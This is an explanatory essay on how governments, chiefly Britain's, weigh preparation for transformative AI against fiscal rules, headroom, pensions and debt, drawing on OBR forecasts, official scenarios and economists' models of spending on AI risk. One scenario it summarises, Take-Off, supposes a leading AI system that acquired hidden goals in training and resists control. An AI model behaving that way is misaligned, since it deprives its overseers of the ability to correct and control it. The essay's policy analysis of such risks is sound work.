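# How governments weigh preparing for transformative AI against taxes, spending and debt

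## What a budget decides and what preparing for transformative AI involves

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and society as much as the industrial revolution did. Nobody knows whether or when it will arrive. Governments that take the possibility seriously need money, skilled staff and ministers' time to prepare for it, and preparation competes for these with hospitals, pensions, defence and interest on past borrowing. The annual budget settles much of that competition. People disagree about how much priority preparation should get, partly because they expect different things of AI and partly because they have different views on which resource governments are short of.

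### How a budget ranks priorities

A budget sets how much the state spends, how much it raises in tax and how much it borrows to cover the difference. Britain's Treasury treats these as a "fiscal triangle". According to PoliticsHome, a political news site, each corner has a very senior Treasury official representing it, and the chancellor, Britain's finance minister, decides between them.

Since 1998 the UK Treasury has mostly set departments' budgets for several years at a time, in spending reviews. *Spending reviews*, an explainer from the Institute for Government, a London think tank, describes the usual sequence. The chancellor writes to each department's minister with the government's priorities and invites bids. The Treasury sets the total using the tax plans and a forecast of how much room it has. Treasury teams then challenge the bids, ministers bargain, and each department receives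 a settlement letter. Because the bids have to fit the total, more money for one department often means less for another. The IFS, an economic research institute, wrote of the 2025 review that meeting the government's aims in some areas would probably require real-terms cuts elsewhere.

These departmental limits cover a little under half of public spending. They come to about £683 billion out of £1,449 billion this financial year, according to the October forecast, *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), from the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the independent body that forecasts Britain's public finances. Benefits, state pensions and debt interest make up most of the rest, which the Treasury calls annually managed expenditure. This spending rises with caseloads and interest rates without anyone having to bid for it.

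Most preparation for AI falls in the half of spending that departments have to bid for. The present limits run to 2028–29 for day-to-day spending and 2029–30 for investment, and the next review comes in 2027. A department that decides today it needs forty machine-learning specialists can take the money from something else, persuade the chancellor to make an exception at a budget, or wait for the next review.

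Governments usually make tax decisions once a year, at the budget, and political promises limit their options. Labour's manifesto ruled out higher rates of income tax, National Insurance (a payroll tax) and VAT. The Institute for Government argued in *How John Healey should approach tax in his first budget* (2026) that this "tax lock" pushed the previous chancellor, Rachel Reeves, to look for minor taxes that damaged business confidence and caused political rows while raising very little revenue.

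Fiscal rules, which are limits on borrowing or debt that a government sets for itself or accepts by law or treaty, constrain both sides of the budget. Britain's main rule requires the current budget, which is revenue minus day-to-day spending, to be in surplus in 2029–30. A second requires the state's debts, minus its financial assets, to be falling as a share of GDP in that year. Since both rules concern a future year, whether the government is meeting them depends on a forecast. Many countries have a fiscal watchdog, such as Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) or the US Congressional Budget Office, make or check the forecasts.

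Headroom is the forecast margin by which a government meets its fiscal rules. In October 2026 the British government had £15 billion of headroom against its main rule, on revenue and spending of roughly £1.5 trillion each. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) put the chance of meeting the rule at 56 per cent. Since the pandemic, the OBR has revised its forecast of borrowing in the third year ahead by £18 billion on average, before counting new policies. Because the headroom is smaller than the average revision, a chancellor has good reason to ask first how any proposal would change the forecast for 2029–30.

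### Why distant or uncertain benefits count for little

Spending on preparation enters this process as a cost in a known year, but its benefits count only if the OBR can quantify them. The OBR raises its forecast of potential output, meaning what the economy can produce without pushing up inflation, when credible evidence suggests that a policy will have an additional, durable and significant effect. An effect is significant if one measure or a package adds at least 0.1 per cent to potential output by the fifth year of the forecast. That is nearly £4 billion of output a year in the economy the OBR expects in 2031–32.

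The OBR has changed its forecast of potential output in response to 13 policies since the Spring Budget of 2023, according to its *Monitoring and evaluating the supply side effects of policy measures*. It made no such change in October 2026, because the government had announced only initial details of its growth policies and the OBR wanted firmer plans and evidence.

Even well-understood investment can have little effect within the five-year limit. *The Missing Link* (2023), a note from the National Institute of Economic and Social Research (NIESR), examined the March 2020 Budget's plan to raise public investment from 2 to 3 per cent of GDP. It found that even a permanent increase of that size builds up the stock of public capital too slowly to make much difference over the period in which the OBR tests the fiscal rules. Similarly, the OBR judged in *The economic effect of policy measures*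 that the October 2024 Budget's net effect on potential output would be roughly nil after five years and positive only from the early 2030s.

Spending on protection against disasters improves the OBR's forecast less than investment does. The central forecast is the middle of a range of outcomes, so it leaves out unlikely catastrophes, and a programme that makes one less likely barely changes it. By contrast, in its October 2026 forecast the OBR credited changes to the tax authority's compliance workforce with £0.4 billion of extra revenue in 2031–32. A team that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities might be worth more than that to the country, but no one can certify the amount.

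The main rule covers day-to-day spending. A new supercomputer is investment, so it barely counts against the rule at first, while the salaries of the people who would use it count in full.

There is a decent case for this strictness. If chancellors could count hoped-for growth in their budgets, such as growth from an AI boom, they would be tempted to spend the money in advance. The Institute for Government notes that chancellors often pencil in implausibly low spending for the years beyond a review and then revise it upwards, probably because low figures make the fiscal rules easier to meet.

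Some preparation is affordable. A unit of several hundred specialists costing £100 million a year would use less than 1 per cent of the October headroom. Such a unit ranks low in the budget process because its benefits have no agreed value, rather than because money is short. Whether money is the main constraint depends on the kind of preparation.

### Four tasks of preparation

Transformative AI is defined by its effects, whereas *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the UK's Government Office for Science, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) by ability, as human-level performance or better across most cognitive tasks. The office, which supports the government's chief scientific adviser, warns officials against fixating on AGI because the term has no agreed definition and AI could transform society well before anyone builds AGI. The definition by effects is also more useful to a finance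 ministry, which has to deal with how AI affects wages, profits and benefit claims.

Preparing for transformative AI involves four tasks that place different demands on state capacity, which is a government's ability to understand a problem, decide what to do and act on that decision.

Understanding the technology means testing advanced models, tracking how firms use them and judging what comes next. In Britain the AI Security Institute (AISI) does the testing; its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The work mainly requires skilled staff, along with some money for computing and some legal or negotiated access to companies' models. It costs little compared with any large department's budget. The Government Office for Science expects evaluation to get harder as systems become more capable.

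Protecting against harm covers AI-enabled cyberattacks, AI that helps people build weapons, and systems that operate outside human control. Law matters most here, followed closely by skilled staff, because a government must be able to impose requirements on developers and must employ people who can tell whether they have been met. Some protective measures, such as replacing old and insecure computer systems, are expensive. Others depend on agreements with other countries, which take ministers' time.

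Adopting AI in public services mainly takes money, much of it spent years before any savings appear. It also takes skilled staff, because a department that cannot judge what it is buying may end up tied to one supplier. Existing budgets handle this task best of the four, because it belongs to a department, has a price, and allows the department to promise savings in return.

Preparing for transformative AI can also involve changing taxes and support for workers. In most rich countries, wages are a large part of the tax base, which is the incomes, purchases and assets that a government taxes. If AI shifts income from wages to profits, or moves the profits abroad, a government may need new taxes as well as new help for people who lose their jobs. Such changes cost little to draft, but passing them takes legislation and a great deal of ministers' time because, as the Institute for Government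 says of tax reform generally, the losers are concentrated and resentful while the gainers often don't notice. The think tank also warned that the October 2026 budget was the UK government's last that would not fall shortly before an election, and so its last chance in this parliament for substantial reform.

Spending on this fourth task comes later and could be the largest of all. Higher unemployment automatically raises benefit spending, which requires no bid and has no set limit. In a March 2026 scenario not specific to AI, the OBR found that unemployment peaking at around 7 per cent could add an average of £20 billion a year to borrowing, more than the entire October headroom.

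### Five futures for 2030

How much of each task a country needs depends on how AI develops, and the British government's main tool for thinking about that is *AI Scenarios 2030*. The Government Office for Science published it in June 2026, with help from AISI and the science and technology department, to replace a set of scenarios it developed in 2023. That set dated quickly. By the office's account, the length of software tasks that leading models could complete in about half of attempts rose from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026.

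The office built five possible futures from six uncertainties and scored each future from 1 to 5 on every uncertainty. Four of the six are the most directly relevant to budgets. A high displacement score means that AI mostly replaces workers, and a high security score means that AI mostly does what its operators intend.

| Future | Capability | Adoption | Displacement | Security | UK economy around 2030 |
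|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | Minimal uplift |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | Modest uplift, heavy layoffs in a few sectors |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 | Growth at early-2000s rates, stable unemployment |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | Recession-level unemployment, most of the expected growth lost |
| Take-Off | 5 | 4 | 5 | 1 | Post-war-boom growth, unemployment above recession levels |

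Even in the Slow Burn scenario, AI writes nearly all code by 2030, though it remains weak at open-ended work, and law and public distrust limit its use. AI is equally capable in the Open Frontier scenario, but freely downloadable models have nearly caught up with the best private ones, so both businesses and criminals can use them cheaply.

The middle two scenarios are the most instructive for a treasury because the same technology leads to different fiscal results. In both, AI can do most of what a remote worker does. In Augmented Growth, firms keep people involved and use AI to produce more, and the economy booms. In Transformation Economy, firms replace staff, only half of the displaced workers find new jobs, and most of the profits go overseas. Wage tax revenue then falls while welfare spending rises, which squeezes the government's budget.

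In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at nearly all cognitive tasks from 2029. The leading system acquired hidden goals during training, resists control, and already runs critical systems. Economic growth is very fast, and the public finances are no longer the most urgent worry.

The Government Office for Science asks departments to test their plans against these futures. For each one, officials should ask how they would meet their objectives, what they would measure to tell whether it was approaching, and where their plan would fail. They should also consider which future they would prefer, how people elsewhere would see it, and how much influence Britain has over the outcome. The office recommends three exercises. In backcasting, officials start from a preferred 2030 and work back to the steps needed now. In stress testing, they check a policy against all five futures to find the parts that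 would work in several. In the third exercise, they introduce shocks, such as a failed policy, a trend that stops or an unexpected event.

The health department has tried a version of this. It assumed AI would be highly capable, kept the three more advanced futures, extended them further ahead, and checked them in interviews with clinicians, regulators and the AI industry. That is a reasonable way to look for weak points. But because the department dropped both futures in which progress slows, it could not answer a Treasury official's first question, which would be which of its plans would waste money if AI disappointed.

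The scenarios are hard to use in a budget. The Government Office for Science gives them no likelihoods because it holds that uncertainty this deep can't be reduced to probabilities. It also assumes no new action by the UK government, so that departments can test their own actions. The OBR, however, has to produce a central forecast with a figure for every year. The Treasury took part in the scenario workshops, but there is no obvious way to include a scenario without a probability in a calculation of headroom. Officials can learn in a workshop that a plan fails in the Transformation Economy scenario and still have no figure to put in a spending bid.

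People who want to close that gap disagree about where to begin, and their answers fall into four positions:

- AI could alter growth, work and national security so much that preparing for it should come before the usual disputes over tax rates and departmental budgets.
- Governments should repair the public finances first, because a state with high debt and thin headroom cannot absorb a large shock from AI or from anything else, and growth that may never come is no basis for a budget.
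- Tax and benefit reform should come first, while most people still earn wages and the state can still tax them, since it will be harder to pay for once AI has eroded the tax base.
- The state should begin by building expert public bodies, because a government that does not understand AI will choose badly whatever it decides to spend.

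## The case for putting AI ahead of ordinary budget disputes

In a January 2025 column, Ryan Bourne, an economist at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, argued that Westminster's fights over budgets and fiscal rules were "sideshows" next to AI and falling birth rates. He wrote that historians a century from now would be more likely to remember 2025 as a milestone for AI, a technology that by then had changed society as much as the industrial revolution did, than to pore over Rachel Reeves's quest for fiscal headroom. He granted that sound budgeting matters, but held that innovation and productivity growth matter far more to people's wellbeing in the long run.

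Bourne's column is about attention more than money. None of the 30 friends and relatives Bourne asked over Christmas regularly used ChatGPT or a similar tool, and the column ends with a resolution to worry less about fiscal rules and learn more about AI. It doesn't propose a programme or a sum to spend. Bourne has also warned against relying on AI to rescue the public finances, so the column's argument does not justify borrowing against future growth.

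### What half a point of growth is worth

The argument is strong because growth compounds. Few people would notice a half-point difference in growth in any single year, but it adds up over decades. An economy that produces 100 today will produce about 152 after 30 years if it grows by 1.4 per cent a year, and about 176 if it grows by 1.9 per cent a year. The second figure is 16 per cent higher (1.019³⁰ ÷ 1.014³⁰ ≈ 1.16).

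The £15 billion of headroom looks small by comparison. A single year of the faster growth adds roughly that much to national output. Both are about 0.5 per cent of GDP, which is about £3.1 trillion, as implied by the OBR's figure for debt interest in 2025–26 of £109 billion, or 3.5 per cent of GDP. Headroom is also fragile. Conflict in the Middle East cut it by more than £8 billion, over a third of its previous level, according to Investment Week's *Budget 26* (2026).

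It is fairer to compare effects on borrowing, because national output is not government money. The OBR calculates that borrowing could end up £50 billion lower if productivity grew half a percentage point a year faster than it expects, and £40 billion higher if productivity grew half a point slower. Either change is more than twice the headroom.

All this shows that growth is valuable, but not that a government can cause it. Most reforms raise the level of output only once, whereas the 16 per cent requires growth to stay higher for three decades. *UK Budget 2025* (Atkinson, Calvello and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the Tony Blair Institute think tank, cites an OBR estimate that the government's core planning reforms will add 0.4 per cent to GDP over a decade. An extra half a point of growth a year adds about 5 per cent over a decade, so a government would need a dozen reforms of that size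 in each of the three decades.

The Tony Blair Institute was more hopeful in 2024, and thought conventional policies such as planning reform and better relations with the European Union could add up to half a percentage point to annual growth for ten years. If so, the compounding example is a good argument for growth policy of every kind, including some of the tax choices that Bourne finds tedious. For example, Atkinson and colleagues estimate that letting firms deduct the full cost of all investment from their taxable profits would raise GDP by 0.5 per cent in the long run.

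Anyone who wants to put AI ahead of ordinary budget disputes has to show that government action would speed up its benefits, because a policy deserves credit only for the difference it makes. The Tony Blair Institute argues that the gains will not come automatically and that ministers must help the technology spread. That is plausible, but private firms build the models and decide whether to use them, so much of the growth could arrive whatever the government does.

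### A second forecast for growth policies

Even an effective policy may not meet the OBR's standard of evidence, especially if it involves new technology. Atkinson and colleagues call the result "growth conservatism", meaning that ministers prefer reforms that have already been tried, because those are the ones that create headroom. They add that the OBR, with a budget of £5.4 million a year, is too small to examine every growth policy in depth. Its judgements matter because, by their figures, a change of 0.1 percentage points in annual productivity growth moves the deficit in the fifth year by about £9 billion.

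Atkinson and colleagues propose that the Treasury publish a report with each budget, estimating how much every major policy will add to growth, when, and on what evidence. The OBR would grade that evidence, perhaps as red, amber or green, and then publish an "Upside Policy Scenario" alongside its usual baseline forecast. The scenario would show the public finances if all the policies worked as the Treasury hoped, and ministers could promise tax cuts on condition that the growth arrived. Atkinson and colleagues want the chancellor to build up more headroom first, because people might otherwise dismiss the more optimistic forecast as a cover for extra borrowing.

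In its 2024 paper, the institute also wanted the OBR to forecast ten years ahead instead of five, which would capture more of the benefits of investments that take a long time to produce returns.

The grading is the best part of the plan because it would cost little and let MPs see which growth claims had evidence behind them. However, Atkinson and colleagues ask for an upside scenario without a matching forecast in which the policies fail, whereas the OBR tests both higher and lower productivity growth. A chancellor close to an election would be tempted to quote the better of two official numbers. Adding a downside scenario would remove much of that temptation. Neither scenario would capture the value of testing AI models for dangerous capabilities.

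### Whether AI would make government cheaper

The Tony Blair Institute also argues that AI can cut the cost of running the state. In 2024 it estimated that, without a change of approach, taxes would have to rise by about 3 per cent of GDP by the end of the next parliament, and by 4.5 per cent by 2040, to stabilise debt. If income tax alone covered the increase, the basic rate would rise from 20 to 29 per cent. The institute calculated that new technology could save £12 billion a year by the end of this parliament, £37 billion by the end of the next and more than £40 billion by 2040.

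Of the £37 billion in savings, £34 billion would appear only if AI saved about a fifth of public-sector workers' time, as the institute expects, and the government used that time to employ fewer people. Most of the remainder comes from a digital identity system and preventive health care. The institute acknowledges that its figures are partly speculative and that people may dislike the job cuts. Even the full £37 billion is 1.3 per cent of GDP, less than half of the tax rise that the institute wants to avoid, so it relies on faster growth to make up the difference.

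In January 2025 the science and technology department (DSIT) estimated in its *State of digital government review* (2025) that full use of digital technology, including AI, could bring the public sector more than £45 billion a year in savings and productivity benefits. Civil Service World reported that Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, called this a "£45bn jackpot", twice the size of the fiscal "black hole" that Labour had inherited.

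Over the following months, ministers attributed £36 billion of the projected savings to simplifying and automating routine work, £4 billion to moving transactions online, and £6 billion to reducing fraud and error. Feryal Clark, the minister for AI and digital government, explained the figures in a note to a parliamentary committee, Computer Weekly reported. The Central Digital and Data Office, a government technology unit, had analysed central government, the NHS and the police, and officials then scaled its results up to the whole public sector. The £36 billion was the cautious end of a range that went up to £72 billion. Clark gave no date for the savings, and officials had not yet worked out what achieving them would cost.

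The £36 billion relies on estimates of how civil servants spend their day. POLITICO obtained the figures through freedom of information requests, and Government Transformation, a trade publication, reported them. The government estimated that administrative assistants, its most junior staff, spend 62 per cent of their time on routine tasks that AI could automate, and that executive officers spend 48 per cent. But AI may not do every routine task reliably, and saving time saves money only if a department employs fewer people or avoids hiring more. Laura Gilbert, formerly the government's head of AI, told the committee that the method was "perfectly good" but also "a guess". Gilbert expected some easy gains at first, followed by many projects in which a year and a half of investment might save 1 per cent.

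The government became more cautious about how much of the £45 billion was cash. In a written answer in April 2025 (reproduced on Parallel Parliament), DSIT expected departments to be able to cut a "sizable proportion" of it from their budgets. In a second answer a month later, it said only that the figure mixed cash savings with other benefits and was meant to "highlight the value at stake". When a peer asked whether the official fiscal forecast included the £45 billion, the Treasury minister Lord Livermore replied that such judgements were for the OBR. Darren Jones, then the Treasury's chief secretary, explained that the 2025 spending review left it out because it was a long-term estimate, and pointed to the target that departments do have to meet, savings of at least 5 per cent by 2028–29.

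Later official figures allow a rough check. The UK government's *Digital and Data Benefits framework* (2026), guidance for officials who write business cases, describes how the Government Digital Service used a language model to identify more than 1.5 million tasks in 200,000 civil service job descriptions and score how far current AI tools could help with each task or take it over. The service put the potential benefit at £6.3 billion a year. Only £1.1 billion of that is lower costs, and the other £5.2 billion is the value of staff time freed for other work. The guidance equates the £5.2 billion with 5.2 million working hours, which would make an hour worth £1,000, so at least one of the two numbers must be wrong. In earlier work the service put the potential in health, education and policing at £23.7 billion, assuming these services can automate between a quarter and a third of their tasks.

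Together these come to £30 billion, not far below the £36 billion for the whole public sector, so the original figure is defensible as an estimate of what staff time might be worth. The cash saving would be much smaller. Cost reductions make up about 17 per cent of the civil service total. If the same ratio held across the £30 billion, budgets would fall by a little over £5 billion a year, before paying for the technology. The estimated saving from moving government services online has also fallen, from £4 billion in the original estimate for the public sector to £1.5 billion in the 2026 guidance.

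The guidance also reports a trial in which 20,000 civil servants used Microsoft's Copilot assistant and saved an average of 26 minutes a day. That is about 6 per cent of their time, less than a third of what the Tony Blair Institute assumes. More capable systems can take over whole tasks that Copilot only helped with, so the time saved could rise a great deal. The government would still have to cut posts to turn that time into budget savings.

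In June 2026 the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* listed four barriers to digital reform, including hype and old, insecure computer systems. Its example of hype was the unsupported £45 billion figure. A saving of £5 billion a year would still be well worth having. But spending reviews already handle promised savings of this kind, so this one is a reason to fund AI within the ordinary budget process rather than ahead of it.

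### How much catastrophic risk could justify

The argument based on catastrophic risk does not depend on AI speeding up growth or making government cheaper. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asked what share of GDP a country should give up to make human extinction less likely. His main calculation counts only people already alive.

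Jones starts from Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of around 0.3 per cent and led Americans to give up nearly 4 per cent of GDP by limiting economic activity. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, the median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. Jones assumes a risk of 1 per cent. American agencies value a life at around $10 million when they set safety rules, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth about $100,000 a person, more than a year's GDP per head.

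Jones concedes that the pandemic was short and that nobody has shown 4 per cent to be the right amount. The comparison is also weak because people in 2020 knew that staying apart slowed the virus, while no one has an equally dependable precaution against advanced AI.

In Jones's model, a typical person divides income between consumption and reducing the risk during a dangerous period, which lasts ten years in the main version. At the end of it, humanity either survives or dies out, and more spending makes extinction less likely. The right amount is the point at which one more dollar does equal good whether the person spends it on safety or on consumption. Jones rearranges that condition into a short formula:

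s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here s is the share of income spent on reducing the risk, δ is the probability of extinction, and V is the value of a person's remaining life as a multiple of a year's consumption. The last term, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent.

In a cautious example, Jones sets η at 0.01, so that raising spending by a tenth would cut a 1 per cent risk only to 0.999 per cent. Average consumption in the United States is about $56,000 a year, and a life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 times that. Multiplying η by the 1 per cent risk and by 180 implies that the country should spend about 1.8 per cent of its income. With American GDP at about $31 trillion, that is roughly $550 billion a year.

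The full model gives larger answers. Jones assumes that money can remove at most half of the risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best budget is then 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. Changing one assumption at a time moves the result a long way:

| Assumption changed | Best spending (% of GDP a year) | Remaining risk (%) |
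|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8 | 0.67 |
| Initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39 |
| Initial risk is 2% | 23.2 | 1.20 |
| Money can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9 | 0.93 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 | 0.57 |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78 |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5 | 0.56 |

More effective spending can lower the best budget, as in the 80 per cent case, because a smaller sum then removes most of the removable risk. But if spending is ineffective enough, the best budget is zero. Jones tests for this by multiplying the share of one year's GDP that people would pay to be rid of the removable risk by the effectiveness of spending over the ten years. With the original assumptions, these are about 0.6 and 5, so the first dollar buys about three dollars' worth of safety. The country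 should not spend that dollar if money could remove only a tenth of the risk instead of half, because it would buy 60 cents' worth of safety, or if the initial risk were 0.1 per cent, because it would buy 30 cents' worth.

Jones then ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen inputs. The risk ranged from zero to 2 per cent, and the share of it that spending could remove ranged from none to all. The best budget averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent of GDP in 65 per cent of runs and zero in 33 per cent. These proportions reflect the ranges Jones picked, not evidence about what safety spending achieves, and a government has to choose one budget without knowing which run resembles its own situation.

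Jones told Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, that the right amount to spend is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". For the United States, the article gives a figure of at least 1 per cent of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. The same share of British GDP would be about £31 billion, twice the October headroom.

The economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner reached a similar view in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). They found that society should be willing to give up at least 10 per cent of consumption every year to avoid extinction, even on the low odds suggested by Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer sceptical of the danger. They conclude that underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal". But their 10 per cent is what people would pay to be certain of avoiding catastrophe, and no available policy offers that certainty.

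Even if the risk from AI is large, the available programmes may not reduce it. Jones calls an η of 0.01 plausible but cites no safety programme whose results support that figure. Money might pay for research that fails, or that makes AI more useful and so speeds up its development. If safety depends mainly on laws, international agreements or a small number of people with the right skills, spending beyond a modest sum will achieve little.

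Spending to reduce extinction risk is also harder for smaller countries to justify, because the risk is global. A country with a tenth of America's GDP can buy only about a tenth as much risk reduction with the same share of its income. On Jones's original assumptions, its first dollar would buy its own citizens about 30 cents' worth of safety, so it should spend nothing if it acted alone and only for their sake. Britain, which is not far from that position, would need partners who also pay, or unusually cost-effective work. Defences against smaller dangers such as cyberattacks are easier to justify, since more of the benefit stays at home.

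These objections are weaker against small programmes than against huge ones. At $10 million each, the lives of the roughly 340 million people in the United States are worth $3.4 quadrillion. Ignoring discounting, a programme that cost $1 billion a year for ten years would pay for itself if it lowered the probability of extinction by three in a million. Nobody can prove that a given programme would achieve this, but the required reduction is small, and some of the money could fund research into what works. To pay for itself, a programme that cost $310 billion a year over the same period would have to remove nearly a tenth of Jones's 1 per cent risk.

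## The case for repairing the public finances first

An ageing population will cost governments more whatever happens with AI. Some economists conclude that ministers should deal with that known problem first and treat any growth from AI as a bonus. A government that counted on an AI boom and never got it would have to raise taxes or cut services in a hurry, with more debt to service. Repairing its finances first would still leave it able to cut taxes or spend more if the boom came.

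### Fifty years of rising costs

The best evidence for this view is the OBR's *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2026), which projects the cost of current British policies up to 2075–76. Health spending rises from just over 8 per cent of GDP in 2030–31 to more than 13 per cent in 2075–76, and state pensions rise from 5 to about 9 per cent over the same period. Total non-interest spending rises from 40 to 49 per cent of GDP. Revenue hardly changes, because people pay most of their tax during their working years.

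| Share of GDP (%) | 2030–31 | 2045–46 | 2075–76 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 8.4 | 10.1 | 13.5 |
| State pension | 5.0 | 5.8 | 8.6 |
| Adult social care | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Education | 4.3 | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| Defence | 2.7 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| All non-interest spending | 39.8 | 42.0 | 48.6 |
| Non-interest revenue | 41.3 | 40.8 | 41.3 |
| Net interest | 3.1 | 5.0 | 12.2 |
| Debt | 95 | 117 | 300 |

Ageing explains three-quarters of the rise in pension spending but little of the rise in health spending. The OBR projects that health spending will grow by 2.5 per cent a year after inflation, with only 0.4 points coming from population changes. Another 1.2 points come from rising incomes, which lead people to want more care. Most of the remaining 0.9 points come from the Baumol effect, the rise in the relative cost of services such as care and teaching when productivity and wages grow faster elsewhere.

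AI could help by making hospitals more productive. If the last of these pressures disappeared, health spending would be only about 9 per cent of GDP in 2075–76. But debt would still reach about 190 per cent of GDP, so even large productivity gains in health care would leave much of the problem unsolved.

The OBR does not expect debt to reach 300 per cent of GDP, because governments would almost certainly act before then. But the projection starts from a favourable position, with revenue exceeding non-interest spending by 1.5 per cent of GDP in 2030–31. Britain has not had a primary surplus that large since 2000–01.

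### Correcting early or late

The OBR calculates how much a government would have to improve its budget to leave debt at 95 per cent of GDP in 2075–76, about where it is now. If ministers made the whole correction in 2031–32 and kept to it, they would need tax rises or spending cuts worth 3.8 per cent of GDP a year. That is nearly £120 billion in today's economy, roughly what Britain expects to raise from corporation tax on onshore profits. If they waited until 2052–53, they would need about 8 per cent, almost as much as departments spend on health. If they tightened in equal steps each decade from 2031–32, the correction would eventually reach 7.3 per cent.

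The late correction is larger mainly because it is spread over fewer years. Correcting by 3.8 per cent of GDP a year for 45 years adds up to 171 per cent of a year's GDP, and correcting by 8 per cent for 24 years adds up to 192 per cent. The total is only about an eighth higher, but people working in the 2050s would bear about twice the annual burden. On the OBR's assumptions, though, GDP per person would be about a third higher in 2052 than in 2031, so it isn't obvious that the earlier generation should pay as much.

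This calculation leaves out stronger reasons for acting early. It holds interest rates fixed however much the government borrows, but in a separate OBR model, debt of 300 per cent of GDP raises them by 2.2 percentage points. Investors could also suddenly lose confidence, and nobody knows how much debt would cause this.

A short delay costs much less than a long one. Spreading the same total over 40 years instead of 45 would raise the annual correction from 3.8 to about 4.3 per cent of GDP. Someone who expects to learn within five years whether AI will transform the economy could reasonably accept that increase. But ministers who postpone the decision once may do it again. In its October forecast, the OBR expected borrowing to fall to around 2 per cent of GDP in 2029–30, two years later than it had forecast in November 2022. It blamed unexpected shocks, weak growth and governments' decisions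 to put off the tightening.

### AI as an excuse for delay

Bourne, who ranked AI above arguments over headroom in a January 2025 column, warned against delay in a later article for the Cato Institute. The OBR warns every year that debt is on an unsustainable path, Bourne wrote, but politicians do nothing because no crisis forces them to act. Bourne argued that AI now gives them a "magic asterisk", a hope that technology will raise tax revenue and fix the NHS without painful reform, and cited the government's £45 billion savings estimate as one example.

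Bourne (2023) had already warned readers of The Times, in *AI can hugely improve our lives*, not to assume that AI would automatically help the public finances.

Bourne gives three reasons why growth from AI might bring the Treasury less than ministers hope. Higher wages would raise the state pension. Better diagnosis and treatment would keep people alive longer, which helps the budget only if they also work longer. And if AI replaced workers and raised the returns to capital, which governments tax more lightly than wages, revenue would grow slowly while voters demanded more support. Bourne accepts that the outcome could be better, but only if several conditions hold at once, including future governments saving the proceeds.

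Faster productivity growth would reduce government debt much more if spending grew more slowly than GDP. In one of the OBR's scenarios, total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital, grows by 1.3 per cent a year instead of 1 per cent. Debt then reaches 180 per cent of GDP in 2075–76 instead of 300 per cent, provided that governments let much of their spending fall as a share of GDP. If spending keeps pace with GDP, as it broadly has for the past 50 years, debt is only slightly below 300 per cent. The Daily Economy's *AI Won’t Fix America’s Looming Debt Crisis* predicts that politicians would spend an AI windfall, because voters enjoy the benefits now and leave the debt to others. Spending it on better hospitals might be a good choice, but it would not repair the public finances.

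American politicians face the same temptation. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, told a G20 meeting that growth was the only way out of debt. The Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Can AI Help the U.S. ‘Grow’ Its Way Out of Debt?* examined his claim. Riedl (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, quantified that hope in *Even an AI-Sparked Economic Miracle Will Not Save the Federal Budget*, an article for the libertarian magazine Reason. The article assumed that AI would add a percentage point to annual productivity growth, about as much as the technology boom of 1995 to 2005 did.

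Under Riedl's more optimistic assumptions, extra revenue and savings on government staff would reach a little over $1 trillion a year by 2036. Supporting displaced workers and losing the taxes they paid would cost about $250 billion. Higher interest rates would cost another $240 billion, as firms and governments competed to borrow for AI investment. Including the interest saved by borrowing less, the government would be about $600 billion better off, against a projected deficit of $4.4 trillion. Riedl estimates that growth could balance the budget only if productivity rose by about 5.5 per cent a year instead of 1.5 per cent.

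A repeat of the 1990s is a modest assumption for transformative AI. Riedl replies that growth of 5.5 per cent would also bring much higher interest rates and demands for a universal basic income, but he does not estimate the deficit that would remain. The Yale Budget Lab is more hopeful about growth. Angelo (2026) reports in *AI could solve America’s $39 trillion debt crisis* that the lab found AI could reverse the rise in American debt, but only if the government did not support displaced workers.

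### Pensions in a wage boom

Britain's state pension shows how growth can raise spending automatically. Under the triple lock, the pension rises every April by the highest of earnings growth, inflation or 2.5 per cent, so in a wage boom it rises as fast as wages.

The OBR projects that in 2030–31 the state pension will take 5 per cent of GDP, while income tax and National Insurance will raise about 18.5 per cent. If wages rose by 1 per cent, and those taxes and the pension rose in step, the extra pension spending would use up about 27 per cent of the extra revenue.

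Bourne's example is harsher because it combines higher wages with higher unemployment. If average pay rises by 10 per cent but 5 per cent fewer people have jobs, the total wage bill grows by only 4.5 per cent, while the pension still grows by 10 per cent. Pensions would then take up about 60 per cent of the extra revenue, before any increase in spending on unemployment benefits. The Treasury would still gain on these two items, but by much less than the rise in wages suggests.

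The triple lock becomes more expensive over the long run because of years when wages grow more slowly than prices or 2.5 per cent. In those years the pension rises faster than wages, and it keeps that gain when wages recover. The Labour politician Torsten Bell (2026), in *The Future of the Triple Lock*, calls this the "ratchet effect". Raising the pension in line with earnings alone would hold its cost to about 7 per cent of GDP in 2075–76, compared with about 9 per cent under the triple lock. More volatile wages and prices would add 1.5 per cent of GDP to the cost, according to the OBR, so a turbulent AI transition could lead to higher pension spending than a steady one.

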